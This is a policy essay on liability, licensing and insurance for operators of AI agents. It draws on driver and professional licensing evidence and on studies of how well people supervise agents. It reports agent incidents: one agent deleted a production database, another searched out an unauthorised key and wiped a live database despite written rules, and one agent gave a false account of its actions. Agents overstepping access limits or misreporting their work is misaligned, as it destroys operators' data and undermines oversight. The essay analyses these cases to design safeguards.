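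A flat premium, though, would give operators no reason to be careful. Suppose that half the customers keep the default spending limit and each cause £100 of expected harm a year, while the others remove it and each cause £1,000. If everyone pays £550, keeping the limit saves a customer nothing. The developer could instead charge £100 with the limit and £1,000 without it, because its software records the setting. The scheme would still not cover people who run free models on their own computers, and a single fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

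The law could also make the developer responsible by default and shift the duty to an operator that alters the agent or removes its safeguards. This fits the cheapest-cost-avoider test well, since the person who switches off a safeguard can prevent the harm by leaving it on. However, alteration is hard to define. Under the AI LEAD Act, a modification counts only if it changes the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use and the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. Removing an agent's spending limit through a menu the developer supplied would probably not count, even if a retailer chose to do it.

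Developers could exploit a definition based on intended use. A developer could write in a refund agent's instructions that nobody should use it to make payments without human approval, then accuse ordinary customers of misuse. A legislature could avoid both problems by listing the safeguards that matter, such as spending limits, approval steps and logs, and requiring the software to record who turned them off. But somebody could download the agent's code and delete the part that keeps this record. Under the AI LEAD Act, this person might well be liable as a developer, but would be no more able to pay than before.

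## What operator competence would mean

On the night of 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the entire course database of DataTalks.Club, an online school, while working on a different website. The school's founder, Alexey Grigorev, had assigned the agent's task himself. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he published as alexeyondata, lists the decisions that led to the loss and the settings he changed afterwards.

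Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move the second website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud equipment and keeps a "state file" of what already exists. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the school's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

He had also left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the school's servers and began building duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the work and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across. The agent swapped this file in without his noticing, then said it would use one command to delete everything on Terraform's list, because this would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded sensible to him, and he didn't stop it. But the list now contained the school's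 real servers, so the command wiped out two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

### Which controls were the operator's

Grigorev says the incident was his fault, and most of the relevant controls were his to set. He could have kept the two sites apart, turned on deletion protection, stored a backup where Terraform could not reach it, and read each plan before it ran. He has since done most of this. The agent no longer runs Terraform commands, and every night a program restores the latest backup and checks that the data are readable.

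He had technical knowledge. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it and that his courses have reached more than 100,000 people.

Responsibility was more divided two months later at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test area when a credential did not match. It searched for another, found an access key that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses, and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. The host, Railway, kept the backups in the same place as the database, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

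Crane blames Cursor and Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower keys were available, but concedes that the process of creating a key did not make the choice obvious. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there and recovered the lost data.

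Both sides are partly right. Railway allowed instant deletion, while PocketOS left a powerful key where its agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, which it ignored. He concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". A competent operator would need to know this before an accident.

Vendors have an interest in the outcome of this argument. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon blamed "user error" for an outage that followed changes made by its own coding agent, Kiro. A standard of competence would help settle such disputes, but it could also give vendors a new way to blame their customers.

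The two deletions suggest five skills, which would apply equally to the retailer's refund agent.

| Skill | What went wrong | What the retailer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | PocketOS's agent found a key that could delete the database | Give the agent a key that can only issue refunds, up to a daily total |
| Testing | Grigorev had never fully tested whether he could restore his backups | Try the agent on old complaints and practice restoring records |
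| Setting approval points | Grigorev let the agent run a command that could delete everything | Require approval for large refunds and any new access |
| Reading logs | Grigorev missed the agent's swap of the state file | Compare the agent's reports with the payment records |
| Stopping and reversing | Grigorev could not restore the data without Amazon's help | Know how to cancel the key and recover mistaken payments |

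Being able to read logs includes knowing to doubt what the agent says about its own work. After Replit's coding agent deleted a database in July 2025, the user told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of what had happened, because it was wrong.

### Drivers, traders and drone pilots

Other fields have had to define competence for people who supervise machines, and they disagree about whom to test.

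Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. The supervisor works remotely and does not have to watch the road continuously. When a vehicle cannot proceed on its own, the supervisor assesses the maneuver it proposes and approves or rejects it. The supervisor must also be able to switch the vehicle off and must contact the passengers if it stops. The 2022 ordinance implementing the law required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, and training on the vehicle. The vehicle's keeper must carry liability insurance that also covers the supervisor.

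The supervisor's job is manageable because the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop if the connection fails. Many agents have no comparably safe way to stop. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished.

Since 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, has required the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm to register, along with those who supervise that work day to day. They must pass the same exam as securities traders. The exam covers trading rules, not programming, because FINRA wanted somebody at the firm to understand both what the algorithm was for and how it worked. A junior programmer who only writes code to order does not need to register. For an AI agent that handles refunds, the equivalent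 would be a consumer law test for whoever writes its instructions.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, tried to go further. Its Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required some algorithmic trading firms to register, test their systems, install risk controls and train the staff responsible. Traders objected most strongly to a provision giving officials access to their source code without a subpoena. The commission withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. Agent operators might similarly object to a license that required them to hand over their instructions and logs.

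The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began by testing individual drone pilots. Its Part 107 rules require commercial pilots to pass a 60-question multiple-choice exam and take refresher training every 24 months. That suits one person flying one drone within sight. For drones that fly themselves over long distances, the agency's Part 108 proposal of August 2025 would drop the individual pilot certificate and make the company responsible, requiring it to hold a permit or certificate and appoint an operations supervisor. This is probably the closest parallel to AI agents, because the FAA proposed shifting responsibility from the pilot to the company as the person's role moved from steering to supervising.

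### The EU's rules after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act already has competence rules for deployers. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, but Article 4 still requires developers and deployers to support "AI literacy" among their staff and others acting for them. They do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. A retailer could probably comply by offering a sensible course, even if the employee who sets the refund agent's spending limit learned little from it.

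Articles 14 and 26 require more, but only for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, monitor it, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign competent overseers, monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and suspend it if serious risks appear. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments delay the high-risk rules, moving the date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

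Neither a coding agent nor a refund agent is obviously high-risk. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 could classify more agents as high-risk, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. The guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if such uses were still feasible and foreseeable.

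Even after the amendments, deployers have no clear obligation to use the developer's oversight measures, and *Regulating AI Agents* argues that those measures may not suit agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a trained employee with a stop button would almost certainly have been too late, but a key with narrower permissions would have prevented it.

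### How well people supervise agents

Many operators rely on approval prompts, in which the agent asks permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well these prompts work. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

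Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most of these prompts with the automated check, so it had a stake in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than Grigorev did. Still, the company's usage data suggest the same thing. Users approve 97% of permission requests, although most of those are presumably safe. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. People may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones, though they may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

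Errors that look like finished work are harder to spot than dangerous commands. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", which passed the automatic checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the work at four or five out of five.

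An obvious failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

Better displays may not help operators judge an agent's work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

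These findings fit what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They also make an operator's confidence poor evidence of competence, so a license based on self-certification would be of very little use.

### Does experience help?

If operators learned to supervise agents just by using them, a license could require a minimum number of hours, as some pilot licenses do. The evidence that operators learn this way is mixed.

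Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, which is some evidence against growing complacency. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

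The study did not measure whether experienced users caught more errors, though it is plausible that they did. They may interrupt the agent more because they attempt harder tasks. Users often interrupted to give the agent missing information or because they found it too slow, and interrupting for these reasons does not necessarily prevent harm.

Dissanayake and colleagues did measure errors caught. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, but programming skill did.

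| Self-rated skill in Python, the language used | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The groups are small, but the pattern makes sense because people need to understand a task to notice mistakes in it. An employee who has handled returns for ten years might therefore supervise a refund agent better than a colleague who uses agents all day but has never read the returns policy.

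Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks, and nobody checked whether it lasted. But operators often don't get this kind of feedback in ordinary work, because they may never hear about a wrong refund they missed.

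Supervising agents may also weaken the skills that supervision depends on. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who stop doing a job gradually lose the ability to judge it. They draw mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, so it is unclear how quickly this happens with agents. If they are right, an experienced returns clerk who starts out as a good supervisor would be a worse one after two years of approving refunds.

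### A practical test

A useful exam would have candidates run an agent instead of answering questions about one. Suppose a candidate has two hours with a simulated shop, a refund agent and a payments account holding £50,000 of pretend money. The candidate first sets up the agent and tests it on 20 old complaints. The instructions leave out the shop's extended returns period, which careful testing would reveal. The agent then handles 60 new complaints and makes four refunds that look right but are wrong, such as one sent to a card that wasn't used to buy the goods. Near the end, it starts paying some customers twice.

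| Task | Full marks for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access | A key that can only issue refunds, capped at £2,000 a day | 25 |
| Test | Finding and correcting the missing returns period | 15 |
| Set approval points | Approving large refunds and new access personally, but not every routine case | 15 |
| Supervise | Finding the four wrong refunds, at five points each | 20 |
| Stop | Canceling the key within two minutes of the first double payment | 10 |
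| Reverse | Using the payment records, not the agent's summary, to find and recover every double payment | 15 |

The pass mark is 70, but candidates fail regardless of score if their agent could have emptied the account, for example because they gave it a key to the whole account. A candidate who misses all four wrong refunds but does everything else correctly gets 80 and passes.

A stricter rule on supervision would fail most experts. Suppose candidates had to find at least three of the four wrong refunds, and spotted each one as often as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed silent defects. About 43% of the advanced group would pass, along with 17% of the intermediate group and 2% of the beginners. If there were only one wrong refund to find, 57% of the advanced group would pass, but so would one in six beginners. It makes more sense to give most of the marks for precautions that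 limit the damage when the supervisor misses something.

The examiners would also have to make different versions of the test equally hard. In the programming experiment, the share of participants who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a candidate's result could depend heavily on which version they got.

Grigorev might well have passed a competence test. He knew how to protect a database, but that night he chose a cheaper setup and trusted a suggestion that sounded reasonable.

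### How quickly the test would go out of date

Parts of a competence test for operators would go out of date within months. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so a good exam would have covered how to answer those prompts. Anthropic then made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans, so a good exam would now cover what the check misses and when to turn it off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

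Agents are also taking on longer jobs. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

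At that rate, the length would grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold in the 24 months between a drone pilot's refresher courses. Ten times 27 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A supervisor who can check 60 refunds in an afternoon may not know how to check work that would take a colleague seven weeks. A license that tested supervision would therefore need renewing at least once a year.

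The part of the exam about limiting access would stay current longer, but examiners would still have to update it occasionally, because more capable agents may be better at finding other keys or ways around a restriction.

### Testing the organization instead

Because individual attention is so unreliable, Mitchell and colleagues focus largely on what organizations can do. They suggest limiting how long anyone supervises an agent, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. The person who approves the agent's work should not benefit from approving it. Auditors should re-examine past decisions and compare the agent's reports with the raw logs.

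Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor notices. A retailer could slip ten wrong refunds a month into the queue, with the payments blocked. If the supervisor caught eight in January and three in June, the firm would know it needed to change something. This would measure attention during ordinary work, which an exam can't do, and it would keep pace with changes to the agent. It is also a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and an employer might use the results to punish staff.

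Their proposals draw on research in other fields, and few have been tried with agents. A firm can also have excellent written procedures that nobody follows. But an inspector or insurer can more easily check whether a firm caught planted errors and restored backups than whether an employee will be alert on a given day.

A one-person business has nobody to rotate with and no second person to approve anything, but its owner could still use a restricted key, deletion protection, a backup in a separate account and a nightly restore test. Grigorev set up most of these within about a day of losing his database. A licensing authority could require such controls from any operator whose agent can delete records or move large sums, and reserve personal exams for people who decide what those agents can access. For small operators, checking the agent's actual permissions and asking for proof of a successful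 restore would be more useful than examining the owner on how backups work.

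## What driver and professional licensing have achieved

A license can reduce harm in four ways: people may learn something while preparing for the test, the test may keep out those who are unfit, the rules may restrict beginners while they gain experience, and the authority may ban people who behave badly. Most plans for examining agent operators rely on learning and testing. In driving, where the evidence is best, restrictions on beginners have reduced harm a lot, while lessons have reduced it very little.

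### Seventy hours of driving lessons

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration spent more than $4 million testing whether driver education prevents crashes. *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009) describes how the experiment's designers listed more than 1,700 things drivers do, asked safety experts how much each one mattered, and built a course of over 70 hours around the important ones. Students practiced in simulators, on closed courses and on real roads, sometimes at night. The usual American course had 30 hours in a classroom and six behind the wheel.

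Researchers randomly assigned 16,338 students in DeKalb County, Georgia, to three groups of about 5,450. One group took the long course, another took a short course of about 20 hours plus one hour on the road, and the third got no formal teaching. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of about 15% in crash rates.

Researchers who compared everyone assigned to each group found that driving courses had either no effect or a harmful one, and the most sophisticated analyses showed harm. Students who took a course got their licenses sooner, so they also started having crashes sooner.

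Comparing only the students who obtained a license, as defenders of driver education prefer, does not show that the lessons prevented crashes. In that comparison, students who had taken either course crashed less in the first six months, and *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2011 reanalysis that put the reduction at 13.1%. But students chose when to get licensed, so the licensed drivers in the three groups were no longer comparable, and those without training reported driving more. The 20-hour course also did as well as the 70-hour course, which should have prevented more crashes if the lessons worked.

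Later randomized trials were smaller and no more encouraging.

| Trial | Participants | Training | Crashes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1982 | About 800 males aged 17 to 19 | Three mixtures of theory, on-road and off-road lessons, compared with informal learning | No difference |
| New Zealand, 1985 | 788 students aged 15 to 18 | 12 hours in class and 16 in a car, compared with no course | No significant difference |
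| Sweden, 1994 | 17-year-olds learning with a parent | Professional lessons as well, compared with the parent alone | More in the first year, fewer in the second, no overall effect |

Australian drivers who took the training scored higher on tests of traffic law and safety than untrained drivers, but they crashed just as often. An exam for AI agent operators could likewise increase knowledge without reducing accidents, so how much candidates learn would be a poor measure of its success.

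One of the few favorable results comes from Denmark, which introduced a compulsory driver training program in 1986. Crashes fell by 35% among the drivers it affected and by 17% among older drivers. Denmark did not assign drivers to the program at random. The program also combined classes, a closed course, night driving and a written test, so it is hard to know which part helped.

From 1993, Louisiana required 15-year-olds who wanted a license to complete 26 hours of lessons costing several hundred dollars, while those who waited until 16 needed only six hours. About a third fewer 15-year-olds got licenses, and crashes per 15-year-old in the state fell by 11% to 20%. The crash rate rose among those who did get a license, so the requirement reduced crashes by discouraging teenagers from driving. A high enough fee might have had the same effect.

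Courses can do harm when completing them earns people a privilege. In many American states, teenagers who take driver education can drive at 16 instead of 18. RealistSec's plan for agents has a similar flaw, because operators who passed its exam would get models with fewer safety restrictions.

Early research made driver education look much more effective than this. A 1964 review counted 30 studies that associated it with fewer crashes, but many of them compared students who chose to take a course with those who did not, and the volunteers were probably more careful already. Insurers can still profit from knowing who volunteers, and in 1952 Allstate began offering discounts to teenagers who had taken a course. A voluntary certificate for agent operators might likewise help insurers identify careful operators, even if earning it did not make them more careful.

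Lessons for people who already drive have also achieved little. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) pooled 21 randomized trials with more than 300,000 drivers. The version for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, included 24 trials, 20 of them on remedial courses. In the 15 trials that reported crashes, trained drivers were 2% less likely to have one, with a margin of error from 4% less likely to 1% more likely. Traffic offenses fell by 4%. Many of the trials were poorly run.

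These trials tested courses for bad drivers, not driving bans. The effect of a ban is harder to measure because authorities ban the worst drivers, who would crash more than other drivers anyway. A ban also doesn't physically prevent someone from driving.

### How well a road test finds bad drivers

Ohio requires applicants under 18 to take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional driving lessons, practice for 50 hours and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. Applicants 18 and older are exempt from these requirements. Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the state's road test in 2018. In their first two months on the road, those licensed at 16 had 26.0 crashes per 1,000 drivers, while those licensed at 18 had 40.6. After the researchers adjusted for neighborhood income and education, time with a permit and test results, the rate for those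 licensed at 16 was still 27% lower. Over a full year it was 19% lower.

This evidence for the training is weaker than it looks, because people licensed between 21 and 24 had skipped the same requirements and had only 27.2 crashes per 1,000. Their age probably helped, but 18-year-olds who have waited to get a license may also differ from other drivers in ways the records do not capture. A randomized trial in Pennsylvania could settle some of this. Its published plan, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, would assign 333 learners to professional lessons, 333 to online hazard training and 333 to a comparison course.

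The Ohio road test measures something relevant to safety, since each failed attempt before passing was associated with 11% more crashes in the first two months. But it is a weak way to exclude dangerous drivers. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new drivers failed once, and that each of them is 11% more likely to crash than the others. Banning all 30 for life would prevent about 32% of the crashes, while banning 30 drivers at random would prevent about 30%. (The 11% is an adjusted figure, and the raw difference is probably larger.) In practice, Ohio licensed 95% of applicants, including most of those who had failed at first.

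The driving test also resembles only part of real driving. Applicants steer around markers, turn, reverse and keep a safe distance while an examiner watches. But speeding is a factor in almost a third of teenage drivers' fatal crashes, according to *Teenagers*, Weast's summary of the evidence for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A teenager who keeps to the speed limit during the test may choose to speed when no examiner is present. Training in skid control even seems to raise the risk of a crash, particularly among young men, possibly because it makes them overconfident.

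### Restrictions on beginners

Graduated licensing lets new drivers onto the road in stages. They first drive under supervision, then get a license that forbids some of the riskiest driving, such as at night or with teenage passengers, and later get a full license. New Zealand introduced the system in 1987, and every American state now has some version of it.

Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. Crashes fell in every jurisdiction. In the five studies that gave adjusted first-year figures for all crashes among 16-year-olds, the per-capita rate fell by a median of 15.5%, with results ranging from 8% to 27%. The median reduction in injury crashes was 21%.

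These studies compared places before and after a new law, or places with and without one, rather than assigning laws at random, so other changes could have affected the results. But stricter laws are associated with larger reductions, as one would expect if the laws work. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared American states between 1996 and 2007. Compared with states whose laws were rated "poor", states with "good" laws had 30% fewer fatal crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds, and states with "fair" laws had 11% fewer.

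Graduated licensing seems to reduce teen deaths mostly by reducing how much teens drive. Gilpin (2018), in *Licensure Provisions, Teen Licensing, and Vehicular Fatalities*, studied states as they adopted different parts of the system at different times, and found that deaths per licensed driver barely changed and that the effects faded once the restrictions no longer applied. An earlier conference version, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, reported that a minimum age of 16.5 or more for driving alone reduced deaths by 14.0% and licenses by 34.9%. Deaths rose by 6.9% when states required more hours of supervised practice. Weast cites other research that links extra practice to lower insurance losses, so the value of practice remains in dispute.

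A good record under supervision is also weak evidence of how a beginner will drive alone. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health put cameras in the cars of 90 teenagers. According to Safety+Health's *Teen drivers’ crash risk spikes after learner’s permit period ends*, a crash or near-crash was eight times as likely in the first three months of driving alone as in the last three months with a permit. The teenagers had presumably not become less skilled, but they no longer had a parent in the passenger seat.

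Some researchers have suspected that the restrictions only postpone crashes. According to *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20*, several studies linked strong graduated licensing to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. One suggested reason was that teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the rules, then start driving with no restrictions. The Governors Highway Safety Association began a project to find out why people who wait until 18 or later crash more than other new drivers (*Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young Drivers*, GHSA, 2025).

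Other studies found no such increase. *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005) estimated that the laws cut deaths among 15- to 17-year-olds by at least 5.6% and found no rise among older teenagers. Weast considers this the better-supported view. So the laws probably prevent crashes instead of delaying them, although there is little sign that they make teenagers better drivers.

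A legislature can also close the loophole. New Jersey applies its restrictions to all new drivers under 21, and crashes among its 18-year-olds fell too. Northern Ireland went further with a scheme it started on 1 October 2026. According to the Department for Infrastructure's *Green light for Graduated Driver Licensing from October* (2026), the scheme covers learners of any age. They must keep a logbook, and those learning to drive a car must wait at least six months before taking the test. The limit on carrying passengers at night is the only rule limited to drivers under 24.

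### Midwives and home repairs

Professional licensing has saved lives where practice was dangerous. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began at different times to require licenses for midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. It may also have slightly reduced infant deaths.

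Training probably accounts for some of the benefit. *Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2015) found that doubling the number of trained and licensed midwives in nineteenth-century Sweden reduced maternal deaths by 20% to 40%. A license requirement alone excludes unqualified people without supplying more qualified ones.

Licensing can also expand a trade. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in American states that began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30% because women had more midwives to choose from, and there was little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. An operator license might similarly expand the use of agents if it persuaded cautious businesses to give a contractor's agent access to their systems.

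The results are worse across a wider range of jobs. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied occupations that some states license and others do not. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. It also reduced the total benefit that workers and customers get from the occupation by an average of 12%. If licensing added $10 to a bill, customers typically thought the service was worth only $8 more. Workers bore 70% of the loss, because higher wages made up for only 60% of the cost of the required training.

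This method leaves out occupations that every state licenses, and licensing did better in occupations where more states require it. It also measures quality by what customers will pay. A customer might pay more for an electrician whose work looks neat, but has less reason to pay for wiring that protects the neighbors from a fire. If a license for agent operators mainly protected strangers, such a study would miss most of the benefit.

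Online customers pay little attention to licenses. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) analyzed hiring on a large American home improvement website. The site verified some professionals' licenses and displayed them on their profiles, so the study could compare demand before and after a license appeared. Customers responded much more to reviews than to licenses. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, in hundreds of job categories, according to JLC's *Research*, a trade magazine's account of the work. An earlier version of the paper (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) found that stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with better reviews or more repeat customers.

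Reviews are a reasonable guide to whether a bathroom is tiled properly but a poor one to wiring hidden in a wall, which may be dangerous for years before anyone notices. A woman choosing a midwife in 1910 could not look up how many mothers had died under each one's care. How well customers could judge quality, along with the fact that a midwife's mistakes could kill, probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

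By this reasoning, a retailer's refund agent is a poor candidate for licensing, because shoppers know whether their money has arrived and can complain in public if it hasn't. A one-person business whose agent can delete a client's records is a better candidate, because the client may be pleased with the work for a year without knowing that a single command could wipe out everything. The effect of a rule against giving agents too much access also depends on how many operators do this now, and there are no figures on this comparable to the death records that Anderson and colleagues used.

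### Widening an agent's permissions in stages

The closest equivalent to graduated licensing would be to limit what an agent may do and loosen the limit as the agent builds up a clean record. For the retailer's refund agent, the stages might look like this (the amounts are invented).

| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Most it can pay out in a day | To reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
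| Learner | Nothing; an employee approves each refund | £0 without approval | Two months and 500 refunds without a serious error |
| Restricted | Refunds up to £50 | £1,000 | Six more months, and a check of 300 refunds chosen at random |
| Full | Refunds up to £250 | £5,000 | None, but a serious error sends it back a stage |

Some of these restrictions should work better for AI agents than for drivers. Police have to spot a teenager driving after hours, while a payment company can automatically refuse every refund above the limit. The daily limit also holds if the employee approves refunds without reading them, and experiments on supervision suggest this will often happen.

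Restricting agents may save less than restricting teenage drivers, however. When a teenager isn't allowed to drive, the trip often doesn't take place. When an agent isn't allowed to issue a refund, the retailer has to pay an employee to do it, and employees make mistakes too.

A clean record is good evidence about common mistakes but almost none about rare disasters. An agent that gets one refund in 170 wrong has only about a 5% chance of handling 500 in a row correctly, so most agents that bad would fail the learner stage. But an agent that deletes the customer database once in every 100,000 tasks would pass 99.5% of the time. After several good months, the retailer could reasonably trust an agent with more £40 refunds, but that record would not justify giving it a key that can delete the database.

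Someone also has to look for errors, or every record will be clean. An operator that grades its own agent has a reason to be lenient. Weast describes a randomized study of devices that warn teenagers when they drive dangerously. The warnings reduced risky driving when parents also received reports, but not when only the teenagers were alerted. An agent's logs might similarly do more good if they went to someone who could narrow its permissions, such as a client or an insurer.

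Driving is a poor comparison in one respect, because a teenager drives one car at a time but a retailer can run 1,000 copies of the same agent. If each copy could pay out £1,000 a day, the retailer could lose £1 million in one day, and a single fault in the model could affect every copy at once. The limit would therefore have to apply to the operator's total payouts across all copies. The copies could also complete 500 refunds in a few minutes without encountering a new kind of fraud or the returns that follow Christmas, so the table sets a minimum number of months as well as refunds.

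Unlike a driver, an agent may also get a new model after it has earned its permissions. If every new model sent the agent back to the learner stage, and the vendor released one every three months, the agent would never get beyond the restricted stage. If the agent kept its permissions through every change, a new model could have full permissions based on another model's record. A workable compromise might be to rerun several hundred old complaints after each update and lower the daily limit for a few weeks. A new tool or key should count as a bigger change than a new model, because it can expose the retailer to kinds of losses that the agent's earlier refunds give no evidence about.

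Exemptions would need the same care as in driving. If the stages applied only to registered businesses, some owners would run their agents from personal accounts, much as some teenagers wait until they are 18 to get a license. A rule modeled on New Jersey's would start every new operator of a payment agent at the same low limit. Payment companies could apply that limit to home users as well, if they could tell that an agent was making the payment.

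## What compulsory insurance has achieved

For decades, American governments have required drivers, employers, oil producers and gas stations to carry insurance or something close to it. Economists have found that more victims usually got paid as a result. Harm seems to have fallen where insurers could check something that mattered for safety and base premiums on it. It may have risen on the roads, where insurers could check much less.

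### How many more victims could collect

Most American states adopted motor insurance mandates between 1970 and the late 1990s. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the differences in timing to estimate their effect. On average, a mandate reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from 12.9% to 10.5%. Checking for insurance when owners registered their cars cut the share by another 1.7 points, while checking after accidents made no clear difference.

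Gas stations came much closer to full compliance. Federal rules issued in 1988 require owners of underground fuel tanks to have cover of at least $1 million per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) reports that regulators believe nearly all owners comply. A buried tank can't move, and in the 1990s Michigan and Illinois each inspected 30% to 40% of their sites every year. But by the mid-1990s, claims had made both states' funds insolvent, so having cover did not guarantee that there was money to pay claims.

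Oil and gas producers often have to post a bond, a guarantee that pays the government if they abandon a well without sealing it. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay for restoring all the wells they covered.

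Texas has required bonds or similar cover from all its oil and gas producers since the early 2000s. It still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed when The Texas Tribune (2025) reported on them. The cost of sealing and cleaning up such wells has since reached a record $202 million, and taxpayers are paying a growing share, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026). Even if every operator complies with a mandate, a low coverage limit can leave much of the damage unpaid.

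### Insured drivers and road deaths

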